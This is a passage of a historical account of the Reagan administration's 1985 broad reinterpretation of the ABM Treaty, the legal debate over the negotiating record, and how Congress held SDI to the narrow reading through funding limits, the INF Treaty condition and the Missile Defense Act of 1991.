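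Without waiting for that, McFarlane said on NBC's *Meet the Press* on Sunday, October 6, that developing and testing defenses based on new physical concepts was "approved and authorized by the treaty." Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, could not establish whether McFarlane had cleared the statement with Reagan. It surprised Secretary of State George Shultz. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, said that the new interpretation would make it "a dead letter." Members of Congress and allied governments also protested.

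On October 11 Reagan met with McFarlane, Shultz, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency. Weinberger strongly supported the broad reading. Shultz reportedly hinted that he might resign. They settled on a compromise, which Shultz announced on October 14 in a speech to the North Atlantic Assembly, a gathering of legislators from NATO countries. He said that the broad reading was "fully justified" but that the question was "moot" because SDI would continue to follow the restrictive reading.

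The compromise kept the program within the old limits while reserving a right to exceed them. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, soon described the restraint as temporary. In response to a reporter's question, he agreed that if the treaty allowed the United States to test exotic weapons, it also allowed the Soviet Union to do so, a consequence that supporters of SDI seldom mentioned. The Soviet government showed no interest in gaining this right. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, called the reinterpretation "deliberate deceit."

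### Sofaer's argument

Sofaer argued that the text was ambiguous and that the broad reading made better sense of it. He read Article II as describing systems that performed a certain function and were made of the kinds of parts in use in 1972. He said other articles used the terms "ABM system" and "components" in ways that suggested the technology of the time. Article III, for example, gives numbers for launchers and radars but none for lasers.

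His best textual argument was that Agreed Statement D would have added nothing if "ABM systems" already included exotic ones. Article III forbids everything that it does not expressly permit, so it would already have banned their deployment at fixed sites. Lawyers usually assume that the parties to an agreement had a reason for each provision. On the broad reading, the reason for the statement is that the treaty would not otherwise limit exotic weapons at all.

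Sofaer said that the negotiating record, which was still classified in 1985, showed Soviet negotiators repeatedly refusing American proposals to restrict future technology. He conceded that the Americans had wanted the narrow reading but said they had failed to obtain it. The argument has some force, because a treaty binds each side only to what both accepted. If the United States could never have enforced a ban on Soviet lasers, it had no duty to observe one itself. Nitze made the same point in 1987: "The Soviets did not bind themselves to the narrow view."

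Sofaer maintained that the Soviet Union began to state the narrow reading only after McFarlane's announcement. Supporters of the broad reading also cited Marshal Andrei Grechko, the Soviet defense minister in 1972, who said during ratification that the treaty did not limit research and experimental work on missile defense.

Irish, a law professor at the University of Michigan, assessed the argument without access to the classified record. From the treaty's text alone he favored the narrow reading, because a permanent agreement meant to end an arms race could hardly leave out new technology. Agreed Statement D changed his mind. He also doubted the American negotiators' claim that they had added "currently consisting of" to make the definition cover future systems, since it would have covered them more clearly without the phrase or with "including" in its place. He judged the broad reading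 more plausible on the public evidence. His article shows that a careful lawyer could reach that conclusion in good faith, but much of his reasoning depended on guesses about documents he had not seen.

### The replies

Harbour answered the argument from Article II by pointing out that the comma before "currently consisting of" makes the phrase add information without narrowing the definition. A rule about "the city's buses, currently consisting of diesel vehicles" would still cover an electric bus the city bought later. John Rhinelander, the legal adviser to the American delegation in 1972, observed that the word "currently" would be pointless if the list could never change.

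The wording of Agreed Statement D is also evidence against the broad reading, because it describes the future devices as "ABM systems" with "components," the same terms that appear in Article V. If a laser is an ABM system in the statement, it is hard to see why it would not be one in the treaty.

The statement had a use under the narrow reading too. The two delegations settled its wording early in 1972, before they finished Article III in late April, so it did not repeat an existing ban when they wrote it. It also supplied a test that Article III lacked. The ban would cover a device "capable of substituting for" a radar, but not an adjunct, the negotiators' term for a device that merely assisted one.

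The most damaging evidence against the administration's reading came from the negotiating record, after Sofaer and Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, published long extracts. In August 1971 Nixon had instructed the delegation to seek a ban on developing, testing and deploying all mobile ABM systems, whatever their technology. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a secret project on land-based lasers, so the instructions protected testing at fixed sites. On August 17 the Americans proposed a version of Article V that named interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices" that could perform the same functions.

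The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov suggested replacing the list with the general phrase "ABM systems and their components." On September 15 he argued that this made the words about other devices unnecessary. Sidney Graybeal, his American counterpart, asked whether the phrase meant "any type of present or future components," and Karpov agreed that it did. Sofaer later argued that Karpov might have been thinking of better radars and faster interceptors. That is possible, but "any type" would be an odd way to describe improved versions of existing components.

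Raymond Garthoff, another American negotiator and later a leading critic of the reinterpretation, added the word "currently." In December 1971 he proposed a definition based on function, followed by descriptions of interceptors, launchers and radars. The Soviet delegate Oleg Grinevsky wanted a connecting phrase such as "consisting of." Garthoff reminded him that both sides expected future systems and offered "currently consisting of" instead. Grinevsky returned the next day with his delegation's consent and confided that some of its members had strongly objected. This exchange explains the odd wording that Irish asked about. Garthoff was amending a Soviet suggestion that might have left out future weapons, rather than choosing the clearest way to include them.

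Irish had also relied on the Soviet refusal to accept a separate American sentence about "other devices." He argued that the Soviets would have had no reason to resist it if they already agreed that the treaty covered new technology. But the record shows that the sentence concerned deployment at fixed sites on land, which Article V did not cover. The Soviets could accept a ban on lasers in orbit, which seemed remote in 1971, and still hesitate to give up lasers around Moscow.

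Sofaer himself conceded in his 1987 study that both sides believed Articles I, II and III together barred the deployment of exotic devices. In doing so he nearly abandoned his argument, because those articles could bar exotic devices only if the term "ABM systems" included them, and Article V uses the same term.

The record is limited as evidence because it consists of American cables and memoranda, not minutes that both governments approved, and because Karpov's answer to Graybeal was oral. Graybeal told the Senate in 1988 that their conversation had been longer and more explicit than the written account, but he was recalling a meeting held seventeen years earlier. Still, every senior American negotiator except Nitze rejected the broad reading, and Nitze had defended the narrow reading in a speech as late as May 1985. William Sims, the lawyer who assembled the record for Sofaer, thought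 it strongly supported the narrow reading.

International law gives more weight to how the parties behaved after signing than to what their negotiators said beforehand. Sofaer accepted that American representatives had followed the narrow reading in talks with the Soviets from 1973 to 1985. Irish thought the U.S. government's public statements had been less consistent, although part of his evidence was an analysis by Sofaer's office. The annual arms control reports that presidents sent to Congress for fiscal years 1979 to 1985 all gave the narrow reading.

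Soviet officials had also stated the narrow reading before McFarlane's announcement. In April 1983 Colonel-General Nikolai Chervov of the General Staff said that Article V banned space-based defenses using lasers and beam weapons. Akhromeyev made the same argument at length in *Pravda* on June 4, 1985, four months before McFarlane spoke. Grechko's 1972 remark is compatible with both readings, since both allow research and tests at fixed sites.

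Nunn added an argument from American law. In 1972 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had told the Senate in writing that the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers. Sofaer's early studies did not include this statement. Sofaer withdrew his claim that the ratification record supported him and blamed "young lawyers" on his staff. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor who had once held Sofaer's post, and Antonia Handler Chayes also defended the narrow reading in an issue of the *Harvard Law Review* that carried an article by Sofaer.

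The treaty's text is somewhat ambiguous, and Agreed Statement D is badly written. But evidence from the negotiations and the years that followed should settle the ambiguity, and it strongly supports the narrow reading.

### Who wanted the change

The reinterpretation began in Perle's office at the Pentagon, according to Irish. Philip Kunsberg, a Pentagon policy official, told the *Washington Post* that he had been astonished by how much the treaty differed from what people attributed to it. Sofaer then produced his study in two and a half weeks. He consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators, Nitze, and the government's own experts on arms control law took no part.

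SDI did not urgently need the broader reading of the treaty. Abrahamson, the director of SDIO, told a Senate subcommittee that the first decisions to go beyond research would probably come in 1991. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who studied the test program under a contract with the administration, concluded that the narrow reading permitted enough testing to resolve all the outstanding technical questions about whether SDI could work.

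Irish offered a political explanation for the timing. Reagan was to meet the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985 and was under strong pressure to promise that SDI would remain a research program. Just before the meeting, newspapers obtained a letter in which Weinberger urged Reagan to reject any agreement that limited SDI to the "narrow and, I believe, wrong interpretation." If Reagan had already accepted the broad reading, he would find it harder to give up in an agreement. This is an inference from the dates and the letter, but it explains Weinberger's and Perle's behavior better than the need for a particular test does.

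Irish reports that the administration threatened in its 1986 arms control statement to adopt the broad reading in practice unless Congress approved the funds requested for SDI. Congress later refused to pay for tests that only the broad reading allowed.

Weinberger's part in this is harder to interpret because any of several motives could explain the letter. He had at first opposed the program, but by 1985 he was in charge of SDIO and was its strongest defender in the cabinet. Officials who take over an organization often adopt its interests, as the theory of policy feedback would predict. He was also loyal to a president who cared deeply about SDI, and he distrusted arms control agreements in general.

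There is less evidence about SDIO's managers. Before October 1985 their reports followed the narrow reading. In 1988 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, complained that no force acting on SDI was "more damaging or more insidious" than the debate over interpretation. Managers may have wanted more freedom to test, but they also had to deal with a dispute that policy officials had started.

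There is no documented evidence that contractors were involved in the reinterpretation. Irish's account of the decision names officials and lawyers but no company. Firms with laser contracts stood to gain from tests in orbit, and they may have discussed the treaty with the offices that managed their work, but their interest in the outcome is not evidence that they influenced it. The firms closest to production had less to gain, since the broad reading did not loosen the limits on interceptor missiles in space.

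McDonnell Douglas, once a Safeguard contractor, afterward provided a clearer example of a contractor seeking a looser treaty. By 1990 it was arguing that a defense of the whole country needed at least six sites and 800 interceptors, eight times the number the treaty allowed. This would have required an amendment, and the company argued for it openly on grounds of geography and numbers.

Most of the documented campaigning by outside groups opposed the reinterpretation. The National Campaign to Save the ABM Treaty issued the former defense secretaries' statement, and the Arms Control Association supplied research and witnesses to Congress. Private supporters of SDI may have encouraged Perle's office, but Irish cites no evidence that they did.

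### Tests that stopped short of a component

The administration also had a less public way to allow SDI tests. Early in 1985, months before McFarlane's announcement, the Pentagon told Congress that its planned tests complied with the narrow reading. *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities* (1987), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a group critical of SDI, called this a "permissive" reading of the narrow interpretation. The Pentagon accepted that Article V covered lasers and other exotic weapons, but it described each device as something less than an ABM component.

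Pentagon lawyers sorted lawful work into three categories: laboratory research, field tests of devices that were not components, and tests of components at fixed sites on agreed ranges. Most of the arguments were about the second category. The treaty did not define exactly when a device became "capable of substituting for" a radar or an interceptor, so a device that was too slow, too weak or too dependent on other equipment could fall outside the ban.

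The Airborne Optical Adjunct was a Boeing 767 that carried an infrared telescope to track warheads in space. SDIO first said it could find targets at long range, follow them and pass them to a ground radar, which was nearly what Safeguard's perimeter acquisition radar had done. When critics pointed out that the treaty banned airborne components, officials emphasized the aircraft's defects, arguing that it could not stay in the air long enough, its computers were too limited and it could not do a radar's whole job alone.

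The Federation of American Scientists replied that a 767 could fly for about ten hours, as long as the Air Force's radar planes could, and that contractors' studies had found fewer than forty aircraft would be enough for a working system. If a component had to do the whole job alone, as the Pentagon claimed, then none of the four kinds of radar in the older Nike-Zeus system would have counted as a component. Each did only one job (finding targets, picking out decoys, tracking warheads or tracking interceptors), so all four would have been adjuncts to one another.

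Zenith Star, an experiment planned for the 1990s, took the same approach much further. SDIO intended to orbit a laser of about two megawatts with a four-meter mirror and fire it at rockets. The laser would have been bright enough to destroy existing missiles from hundreds of kilometers away. In 1988 a Pentagon memorandum called the plan "fully compliant." Its reasons included the laser's slow turning, batteries that lasted half an hour and then took a day to recharge, and targets that would accelerate downward, whereas a real missile accelerates upward. Soviet observers could not have checked most of these features from outside, and engineers could perhaps have changed some of them quickly.

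In 1988 Brent Scowcroft, later President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, proposed a better standard, which was for American officials to ask whether they would object if they saw the Soviets conducting the same test. The Zenith Star laser test would surely have failed that standard, since the Pentagon had spent years warning about much weaker Soviet lasers.

Some large experiments raised no such difficulty. In February 1988 the Delta 181 mission released fourteen objects in space, including imitation warheads and decoys, and observed them with several kinds of sensor without trying to intercept anything. By 1990 no SDI test had clearly violated the treaty under the narrow reading. A September 1986 test probably came closest, when one satellite rammed another that was firing its engine to imitate the upper stage of a Soviet missile.

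This method was more useful to the program than the broad reading. It applied to interceptors and sensors as well as lasers, and the Pentagon could decide each case in secret. Opponents could attack the single claim McFarlane had announced, but it was much harder for them to stir up public controversy over a judgment about a telescope's field of view.

### Proposals for numerical limits

By 1987 scientists in both countries were proposing to replace these arguments with measurements. The treaty already contained a precedent. The negotiators had defined a large radar by multiplying its power by the area of its antenna and setting a limit of three million. American and Soviet experts had discussed similar limits for newer devices since 1984, and at a forum in Moscow in February 1987 they endorsed the idea. That September the Federation of American Scientists published specific figures:

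| Subject | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Lasers | Brightness of 10¹⁹ watts per steradian |
| Interception tests above 40 kilometers | No approach within 10 kilometers of a target at more than 10 meters per second |
| Mirrors in space, mirrors that aim lasers, and telescope windows on aircraft | 5 square meters |
| Nuclear reactors in orbit | 5 kilograms of fuel |
| Large radars | A cap on their number, perhaps 15 antenna faces, and a lower power limit |
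| Payloads launched into orbit | 300 tons a year |

Brightness measures how much power a laser concentrates into a narrow cone, and steradians measure the cone's width. A laser's maximum brightness rises in proportion to its power and the area of its mirror, and falls with the square of the light's wavelength. Observers can estimate all three from outside, although the federation expected this to require monitoring stations near laser sites.

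Zenith Star shows why the proposal combined several limits. Its brightness would have been about 10¹⁸ watts per steradian, a tenth of the federation's limit, so the brightness limit alone would have allowed the test. But its round mirror, four meters across, would have had an area of about 12.6 square meters, two and a half times the limit for mirrors. The federation set a generous brightness limit because it wanted to prevent an effective defense, which would need lasers hundreds or thousands of times brighter still, rather than ban every laser that could damage a missile. It estimated that the limit would give each side five to ten years' warning.

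Numerical limits would still have left some disputes. Engineers could design a test to fall just below a threshold, and a sensor that only receives heat or light is much harder to monitor than a radar that sends out signals. Both governments would also have had to revise the limits as technology improved. But a dispute over the size of a mirror is easier to settle than one over whether a device is "capable of substituting for" something else.

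Soviet negotiators were moving toward such an arrangement. In early 1985 they had wanted to ban even research on space defenses. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 Gorbachev proposed to confine tests of space-based elements to laboratories, and in April 1987 he suggested that experts from both countries draw up a list of devices that neither could put into space. Nitze said publicly that he was interested in an agreement of this kind.

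The two governments had set up a working group in Geneva that January to discuss what the treaty permitted. The American members had instructions only to repeat the broad reading, and a presidential directive barred them from discussing the limits on testing in detail.

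## How Congress used money and ratification to hold the treaty's meaning

After October 1985 the Reagan administration followed the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty but claimed the right to stop whenever it chose. Most Senate Democrats and a few Republicans wanted to take that choice away. They could not make a president accept their legal opinion, but they could refuse to fund tests in space, and Reagan would need the Senate's approval for the next arms control treaty he signed.

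### Getting the negotiating record

Sofaer's case depended on classified documents from the 1971 and 1972 negotiations, which senators had never seen. Nunn and William Cohen, a Maine Republican, asked for them, with support from the Republican Richard Lugar and the Democrat Claiborne Pell. Frye wrote in a November 1986 newspaper article, *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact*, that the administration wanted the Senate to accept its conclusions without examining the evidence. The administration handed over the papers only after many months. Republicans still controlled the Senate at the time, so this effort did not depend on a Democratic majority.

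Frye, who worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the Senate's powers were at stake. If a president could reinterpret a treaty at will, later presidents could tell senators whatever would win their consent and then change the treaty's meaning. He also pointed to the public record, which showed that James Buckley, one of the two senators who opposed the treaty in 1972, had done so because it prohibited developing and testing space-based lasers.

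The fullest account of what followed is *The Treaty Power* (1989), by two participants: Joseph Biden, a Delaware Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, and John Ritch, a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee's staff. *The Treaty Power* describes the record as hundreds of pages of American memoranda, which the Senate kept in a special room in the Capitol. Some senators had opinions about the record without having mastered it, and no one had defined what belonged in it. In March 1987, seventeen months after the administration announced the broad reading, Sofaer told a hearing that documents were still turning up in boxes from storage.

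Nunn presented his own study to the Senate that month. He concluded that the administration was wrong about the 1972 ratification debate, the two governments' conduct since then, and the negotiating record. His judgment carried unusual weight because he chaired the Armed Services Committee and, as one of the Senate's strongest supporters of spending on SDI, was hard to dismiss as an opponent looking for a legal excuse.

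Reagan sent Congress a 300-page reply by Sofaer in May, and the dispute over the record continued. But Nunn and Levin had already made it difficult to argue that the Senate of 1972 had approved the broad reading. Sofaer increasingly argued instead that a president was not bound by much of what officials had told the Senate. That argument applied to every treaty, so it gave senators with little interest in laser weapons a reason to join the dispute.

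### The Levin–Nunn provision

In the spring of 1987 Nunn and Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, amended the annual defense bill to bar the Pentagon from spending money on tests that violated the narrow reading unless both houses of Congress approved. Cohen joined all eleven Democrats on the Armed Services Committee in voting for the restriction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes for 'Star Wars' Curbs*.

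Republicans filibustered, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and in May the Democrats got only 52, with 36 against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bid to Break Filibuster on Defense Fails*. Bob Dole of Kansas, the Republican leader, said that the president could not negotiate with the Soviets and Congress at the same time. Levin replied that Reagan was asking for a blank check to use after deciding which reading of the treaty to follow.

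The American negotiators in Geneva could only repeat the broad reading, so there was little negotiation on this point for Congress to disrupt. Dole's objection would be strong if Congress were giving away something the negotiators were trying to trade.

The filibuster lasted four months, even though the administration had proposed no tests for the next two years that would break the narrow reading. Nunn expected to outlast it because the restriction was part of a $303 billion bill that the Pentagon needed. On September 17 John Warner of Virginia proposed removing the restriction, and the Senate set his amendment aside by 58 votes to 38, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 100th Congress > Senate > Vote 248*. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of ‘Star Wars’ System* called this a party-line vote, but the Democrats had fewer than 58 seats, so a few Republicans must have joined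 them.

The White House threatened a veto, and Pete Wilson, a California Republican, said his side had the votes to sustain it. Nunn answered that he would vote to give SDI considerably less money if Reagan insisted on a free hand. Levin gave a similar warning.

Reagan had also linked the treaty to the budget, but in the opposite direction. A White House statement of May 20, published by the Reagan Library (1987), said he had seen no need to redesign SDI around the broad reading as long as the program was "adequately supported." This was a milder version of the administration's 1986 threat. It was weak because more ambitious tests would have required more money from the same Congress.

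### What the November compromise restricted

Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, reached a compromise with House and Senate negotiators on November 17, three weeks before Gorbachev was due in Washington to sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A veto would have reopened the quarrel during the summit. Les Aspin, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, explained the compromise in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved*. The law would not require the White House to endorse the narrow reading, and the White House would not violate that reading in the coming year.

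The act that Congress passed in December did this indirectly. Section 225 allowed the Pentagon to spend its fiscal 1988 money, and anything left from earlier years, only on ABM development and tests consistent with a report that SDIO had submitted in April. It did not mention either reading of the treaty. The limit also covered equipment, including modified launch vehicles and parts ordered long in advance, so the Pentagon could not use that money to stockpile hardware for forbidden tests. Section 226 prohibited deploying any ABM system without a new law and, unlike the limit on testing, had no expiry date.

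The deal had little immediate effect on SDI. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM deal won't slow '88 SDI tests* explained that a Pentagon review board had already decided that all nine major experiments planned through 1989 complied with the narrow reading. SDIO could have prepared one test in 1988 that only the broad reading allowed, but it would have had to rearrange its schedule substantially. Its scientists also remained free to plan such tests. One congressional aide called the arrangement a game, but thought it important that the White House had for the first time accepted limits on SDI from Congress.

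The compromise also left the Pentagon's generous definitions in place. Because the law used SDIO's own plans as its standard, Congress in effect accepted the judgment that devices such as the Airborne Optical Adjunct did not qualify as ABM components. Congress had blocked the broad reading of the treaty for a year, but the Pentagon could still interpret the narrow reading loosely.

SDIO wanted more freedom. In a report that the newspaper quoted, it warned that delay in adopting the broad reading would raise costs and cause further delays, and said it could have four of the more ambitious tests ready by 1990. This is better evidence of what SDIO wanted than anything known from 1985. But Congress had required the Pentagon to describe what the broad reading would allow, so SDIO may have been answering Congress rather than starting a campaign.

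### A smaller budget that still grew

The same bill settled SDI's budget for fiscal 1988. *SDI and the Lawyers* (Kaman, Loprest and colleagues, 1989) gives Reagan's request as $5.8 billion, the Senate's figure as $4.5 billion and the House's as $3.12 billion. The final bill provided $3.9 billion, close to the midpoint between the two houses and about a third less than the request. The act capped the Pentagon's part at $3.621 billion, and the rest was probably for the Department of Energy.

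That year's cut was somewhat deeper than usual. Gallagher finds that appropriations for strategic defense averaged 26 percent below the president's requests from fiscal 1986 to fiscal 1993. In a 2010 study for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency that is sympathetic to SDI, Peter Pry writes that Congress "regularly halved" the requests in the program's first five years. The figures for fiscal 1988 do not support this, though that year was one of the most bitterly contested.

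Gallagher also argues that the administration accepted the narrow reading only when Congress threatened to remove all of SDI's money for fiscal 1988. This probably overstates the threat's effect. Reagan had kept the program within the narrow reading since 1985, and in September 1987 Nunn was threatening to cut its funding sharply, not eliminate it. Congress's control of the money more likely turned a policy that Reagan could have changed at any time into a legal limit for a year.

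Most members of Congress did not want to end SDI. The Pentagon's missile defense funding rose by about 12 percent in fiscal 1988, when Congress supposedly brought the program under control. Even the Senate bill containing the Levin–Nunn provision would have increased SDI's budget by 22 percent.

The 1987 act also protected the businesses that depended on this money and gave more people a stake in missile defense. It barred the Pentagon from giving SDI contracts to foreign firms or governments unless the secretary of defense certified that no American company could do the work competently at the same price. The ban had exceptions, including one for work done in the United States. The act set aside $15 million for medical uses of a type of laser that SDI was developing. It also authorized a new research center to advise the program, although the Pentagon could not award the contract for it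 before October 1989.

Some of the act's conditions had the opposite effect. The act required an open competition to run the research center and barred the center from hiring anyone who had worked at SDIO in the previous two years. These conditions partly addressed the Council on Economic Priorities' complaint about conflicts of interest. Gallagher adds that the budget cuts left SDIO with less money for research contracts, and so less able to win the support or silence of scientists who might have criticized it.

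A smaller budget threatened a company with a research contract more immediately than a ban on tests that nobody had scheduled. Many contractors could therefore have accepted Levin's offer of more money in return for respecting the treaty. None of these accounts shows contractors lobbying on either side of the Levin–Nunn fight, so their actual preferences remain a guess.

### The condition on the INF Treaty

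Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. It required the United States to destroy 859 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,836, according to Kaman and colleagues. At the same summit, the two leaders agreed to disagree about SDI. The administration said their joint statement permitted tests in space, but Gorbachev did not interpret it that way.

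The treaty gave senators a chance to answer Sofaer's constitutional claim. He had told a joint hearing in 1987 that the Senate consents to the treaty the president made, "irrespective of the explanations" it received. Biden asked him to repeat that. In a letter of March 1988, the White House put the claim more carefully, saying that an interpretation bound the president only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it when consenting.

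Biden and Ritch explain why it would be nearly impossible to pass all of these tests, reasonable as they seem. Nobody can say how many senators must speak before the Senate has "generally understood" something, or prove why a hundred people voted as they did. Senators also spend the least time discussing provisions everyone agrees on, so a president could most easily reinterpret the points that had been clearest at the time.

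Biden proposed attaching a condition to the Senate's consent to the INF Treaty. It would require the United States to interpret the treaty according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared when the Senate approved it. Evidence of that understanding would come first from the treaty's text and then from what the president's representatives had authoritatively told the Senate the treaty meant. A president could adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate approved a new treaty or protocol, or if Congress passed a law.

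The condition explicitly cited the Constitution as its basis. The administration tried to have this reference removed, but Biden's allies refused. If the Senate had presented the rule as a special requirement for the INF Treaty, a president could have argued that it did not apply to the ABM Treaty, which had no such condition.

The Foreign Relations Committee adopted the condition by 12 votes to 7. Before the floor vote, Cohen suggested adding that provisions on which the president and the Senate had reached no common understanding would be interpreted under ordinary American law. The addition changed little, but it let Republicans support the condition without directly repudiating Reagan. On May 26, 1988, the Senate approved the condition 72 to 27, with Dole and Lugar in favor. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, then tried to write the White House's three tests into the condition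 and lost 30 to 67. The Senate approved the treaty itself the next day, 93 to 5.

### Reagan's objections and the Senate's reply

Reagan set out his objections in a letter of June 10, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1988). He wrote that a Senate condition could not change the powers the Constitution gave the president. He also complained that the condition ranked officials' statements to the Senate above the intentions of the two parties, the negotiating record and the parties' later conduct. A treaty could then have one meaning under international law and a stricter one at home that bound only the United States.

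The Senate and the Soviets could understand a treaty differently if an official told the Senate that the Soviets had accepted a ban when they had not. The Foreign Relations Committee had already replied that officials should explain treaties accurately. If a conflict arose anyway, the president could negotiate with the other country or withdraw. The committee's answer does not remove the risk, but it makes the negotiators responsible for avoiding the mistake, and they are best able to do so. Biden and Ritch report that Sofaer and his allies could not name a real case of such a conflict.

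Pell, by then the committee's chairman, answered the constitutional point by arguing that a president has no authority to ratify a treaty until the Senate consents, so a president who acts on that consent must accept its conditions. Nunn called the letter "entertaining but irrelevant," since the condition had become law with the treaty. Reagan had in any case conceded a good deal by promising not to change the interpretation of the INF Treaty that his officials had presented, and he did not expect the disagreement to have any practical effect.

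Strictly speaking, the condition applied only to the INF Treaty, and it did not settle the factual dispute over what the ABM Treaty's negotiators had agreed. But senators on both sides said during the debate that its principle would apply to every treaty. The Senate later made this explicit in a resolution printed in the Congressional Record (1998).

The condition also had a weakness that its supporters may not have foreseen, since a law needs only a majority in each house, while an amended treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. According to the Congressional Record, Biden acknowledged in 1997 that the Clinton administration had originally wanted both houses to approve an arms agreement by ordinary legislation. He read from a 1996 Justice Department memorandum that drew on his own condition.

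### Why the narrow reading survived until 1993

The limit on testing applied only to money through fiscal 1988, so its supporters had to win again the next year. In May 1988 the House voted 252 to 159 to ban space tests in fiscal 1989 that violated a strict reading of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times' *The House* (1988) reported. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, objected that the amendment ignored current violations of the same treaty. His side had a fair complaint that the restriction was one-sided, because the Soviet Union was building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that the treaty did not allow. Reagan vetoed that year's defense bill over provisions he thought would damage SDI, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Armed Services Committee's About Face on the Missile Defense Act*.

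Congress nevertheless continued to restrict SDI. In 1989 Malcolm Wallop, the Wyoming senator who had promoted space lasers a decade earlier, complained that Congress had limited the program so tightly that the Pentagon probably could not decide whether to begin full-scale development.

Congress could easily restrain SDI through its funding because the program had nothing in service. Its scientists needed new money every year, and a test in orbit required years of expensive preparation, so Congress could stop a test by refusing to fund it. Once the Pentagon had a working defense, a cut would mean taking protection away from the public, which would be much harder to explain to voters.

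The funding restriction also depended on who controlled the Senate. Democrats took over in January 1987, and Nunn's committee approved the restriction on testing within months. Under a Republican chairman, the amendment might never have reached the floor. Support from Republicans such as Cohen still helped, because it made the fight harder to portray as a partisan attack on Reagan.

The Soviet government also helped Congress by continuing to insist on the narrow reading. Biden and Ritch report that Reagan's refusal to reaffirm or renegotiate the treaty was holding up an agreement on long-range weapons. A president who adopted the broad reading would therefore have risked losing that agreement. If Gorbachev had accepted the broad reading, senators could still have objected on constitutional grounds, but they could no longer have warned of diplomatic harm.

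According to *Cold War Termination*, an encyclopedia article from American Foreign Relations, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also sided with the Democrats on the treaty's meaning. They insisted that SDI weapons go through the Pentagon's normal review, in which reviewers first asked what a weapon could accomplish. The reviewers spent much of 1987 on SDIO's first plan, which was mostly theoretical. Congress may therefore get credit for delays that would have happened anyway.

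Reagan never gave up the legal claim, and the yearly limits did not require him to. The Clinton administration dropped the claim in July 1993, when Thomas Graham, the acting director of the arms control agency, informed Pell that the administration considered the narrow reading correct. This conceded little, because the administration had already turned away from weapons in space.

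## How Congress made a nationwide missile defense national policy

In 1987 Congress used the annual defense bill to keep SDI within the ABM Treaty. Article I of the treaty banned a defense of either country's whole territory, but Congress made such a defense a national goal in 1991 and national policy in 1999. Neither law ordered anyone to break the treaty, which helps explain why so many members could vote for both.

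### The Missile Defense Act of 1991

Sam Nunn and John Warner had fought each other over the treaty in 1987. By 1991 they were the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and they agreed on a narrower purpose for SDI. Their system would mainly stop accidental launches and long-range missiles fired by Third World dictators or terrorists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Passes B-2 Funding, ‘Star Wars’ Compromise* (1991). President George H. W. Bush wanted a much larger system, which Gallagher describes as 1,000 interceptors in orbit and another 750 to 1,000 on the ground at six sites, for an estimated $46 billion over 14 years.

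Congress enacted the final compromise in *Public Law 102-190* (1991), which set the goal of a "highly effective defense of the United States" against limited attacks. As a first step, the Pentagon was to develop 100 ground-based interceptors for a single site that complied with the treaty, ready to deploy by fiscal 1996. Congress also urged Bush to negotiate amendments that would permit more sites, more interceptors and wider use of sensors in space. As 1996 approached, the president and Congress were to review the talks and consider the United States' options under the treaty, including withdrawal.

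These aims conflicted because the ABM Treaty allowed the single site but not the national defense it was meant to lead to. The drafters put off the conflict by treating the site as a first step and leaving the rest to negotiation. They also added a section stating that nothing in the act authorized a violation of the treaty or gave final approval even to a lawful deployment.

The roll call records of the U.S. Senate show how broad the agreement was.

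| Senate vote, 1991 | Result |
|---|---|
| Albert Gore's alternative strategy for SDI | Rejected, 39–60 |
| Jeff Bingaman's alternative strategy for SDI | Rejected, 43–56 |
| Carl Levin's policy statement on continued adherence to the treaty | Approved, 99–0 |
| Motion to block a cut in SDI's funding | Approved, 60–38 |
| Motion to keep the deployment date | Approved, 64–34 |
| Final defense bill | Approved, 79–15 |

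At least 63 of the 64 senators who voted to keep the deployment date had also voted for Levin's statement. They wanted both a nationwide missile defense and the ABM Treaty, and the compromise let them avoid choosing between the two.

The Gulf War did more for the act than any contractor is known to have done. Americans had watched on television as Patriot interceptors were fired at Iraqi Scuds, and supporters argued that the war had demonstrated the need for missile defenses. Gallagher calls the early claims that Patriot was 80 to 100 percent effective highly exaggerated, but Congress did not know that yet. Scuds were short-range missiles, though, and Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, drew the more direct lesson when he proposed spending the same $4.6 billion with an emphasis on theater defenses. The war made missile defense seem urgent, but senators needed a further argument to justify interceptors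 in North Dakota.

The act allowed up to $40 million for bringing the old Safeguard site near Grand Forks out of its deactivated state, transferred about 473 acres at Nekoma to the Army, and waived any requirement to study other locations. These provisions benefited North Dakota, but the treaty can explain them without any favoritism toward the state. It permitted the United States one site, and Grand Forks already had it.

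### The retreat of 1992

The coalition lasted about a year. On July 24, 1992, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut $1.1 billion from Bush's $5.4 billion request for SDI and to delay the first site until 2002, the Heritage Foundation reported.

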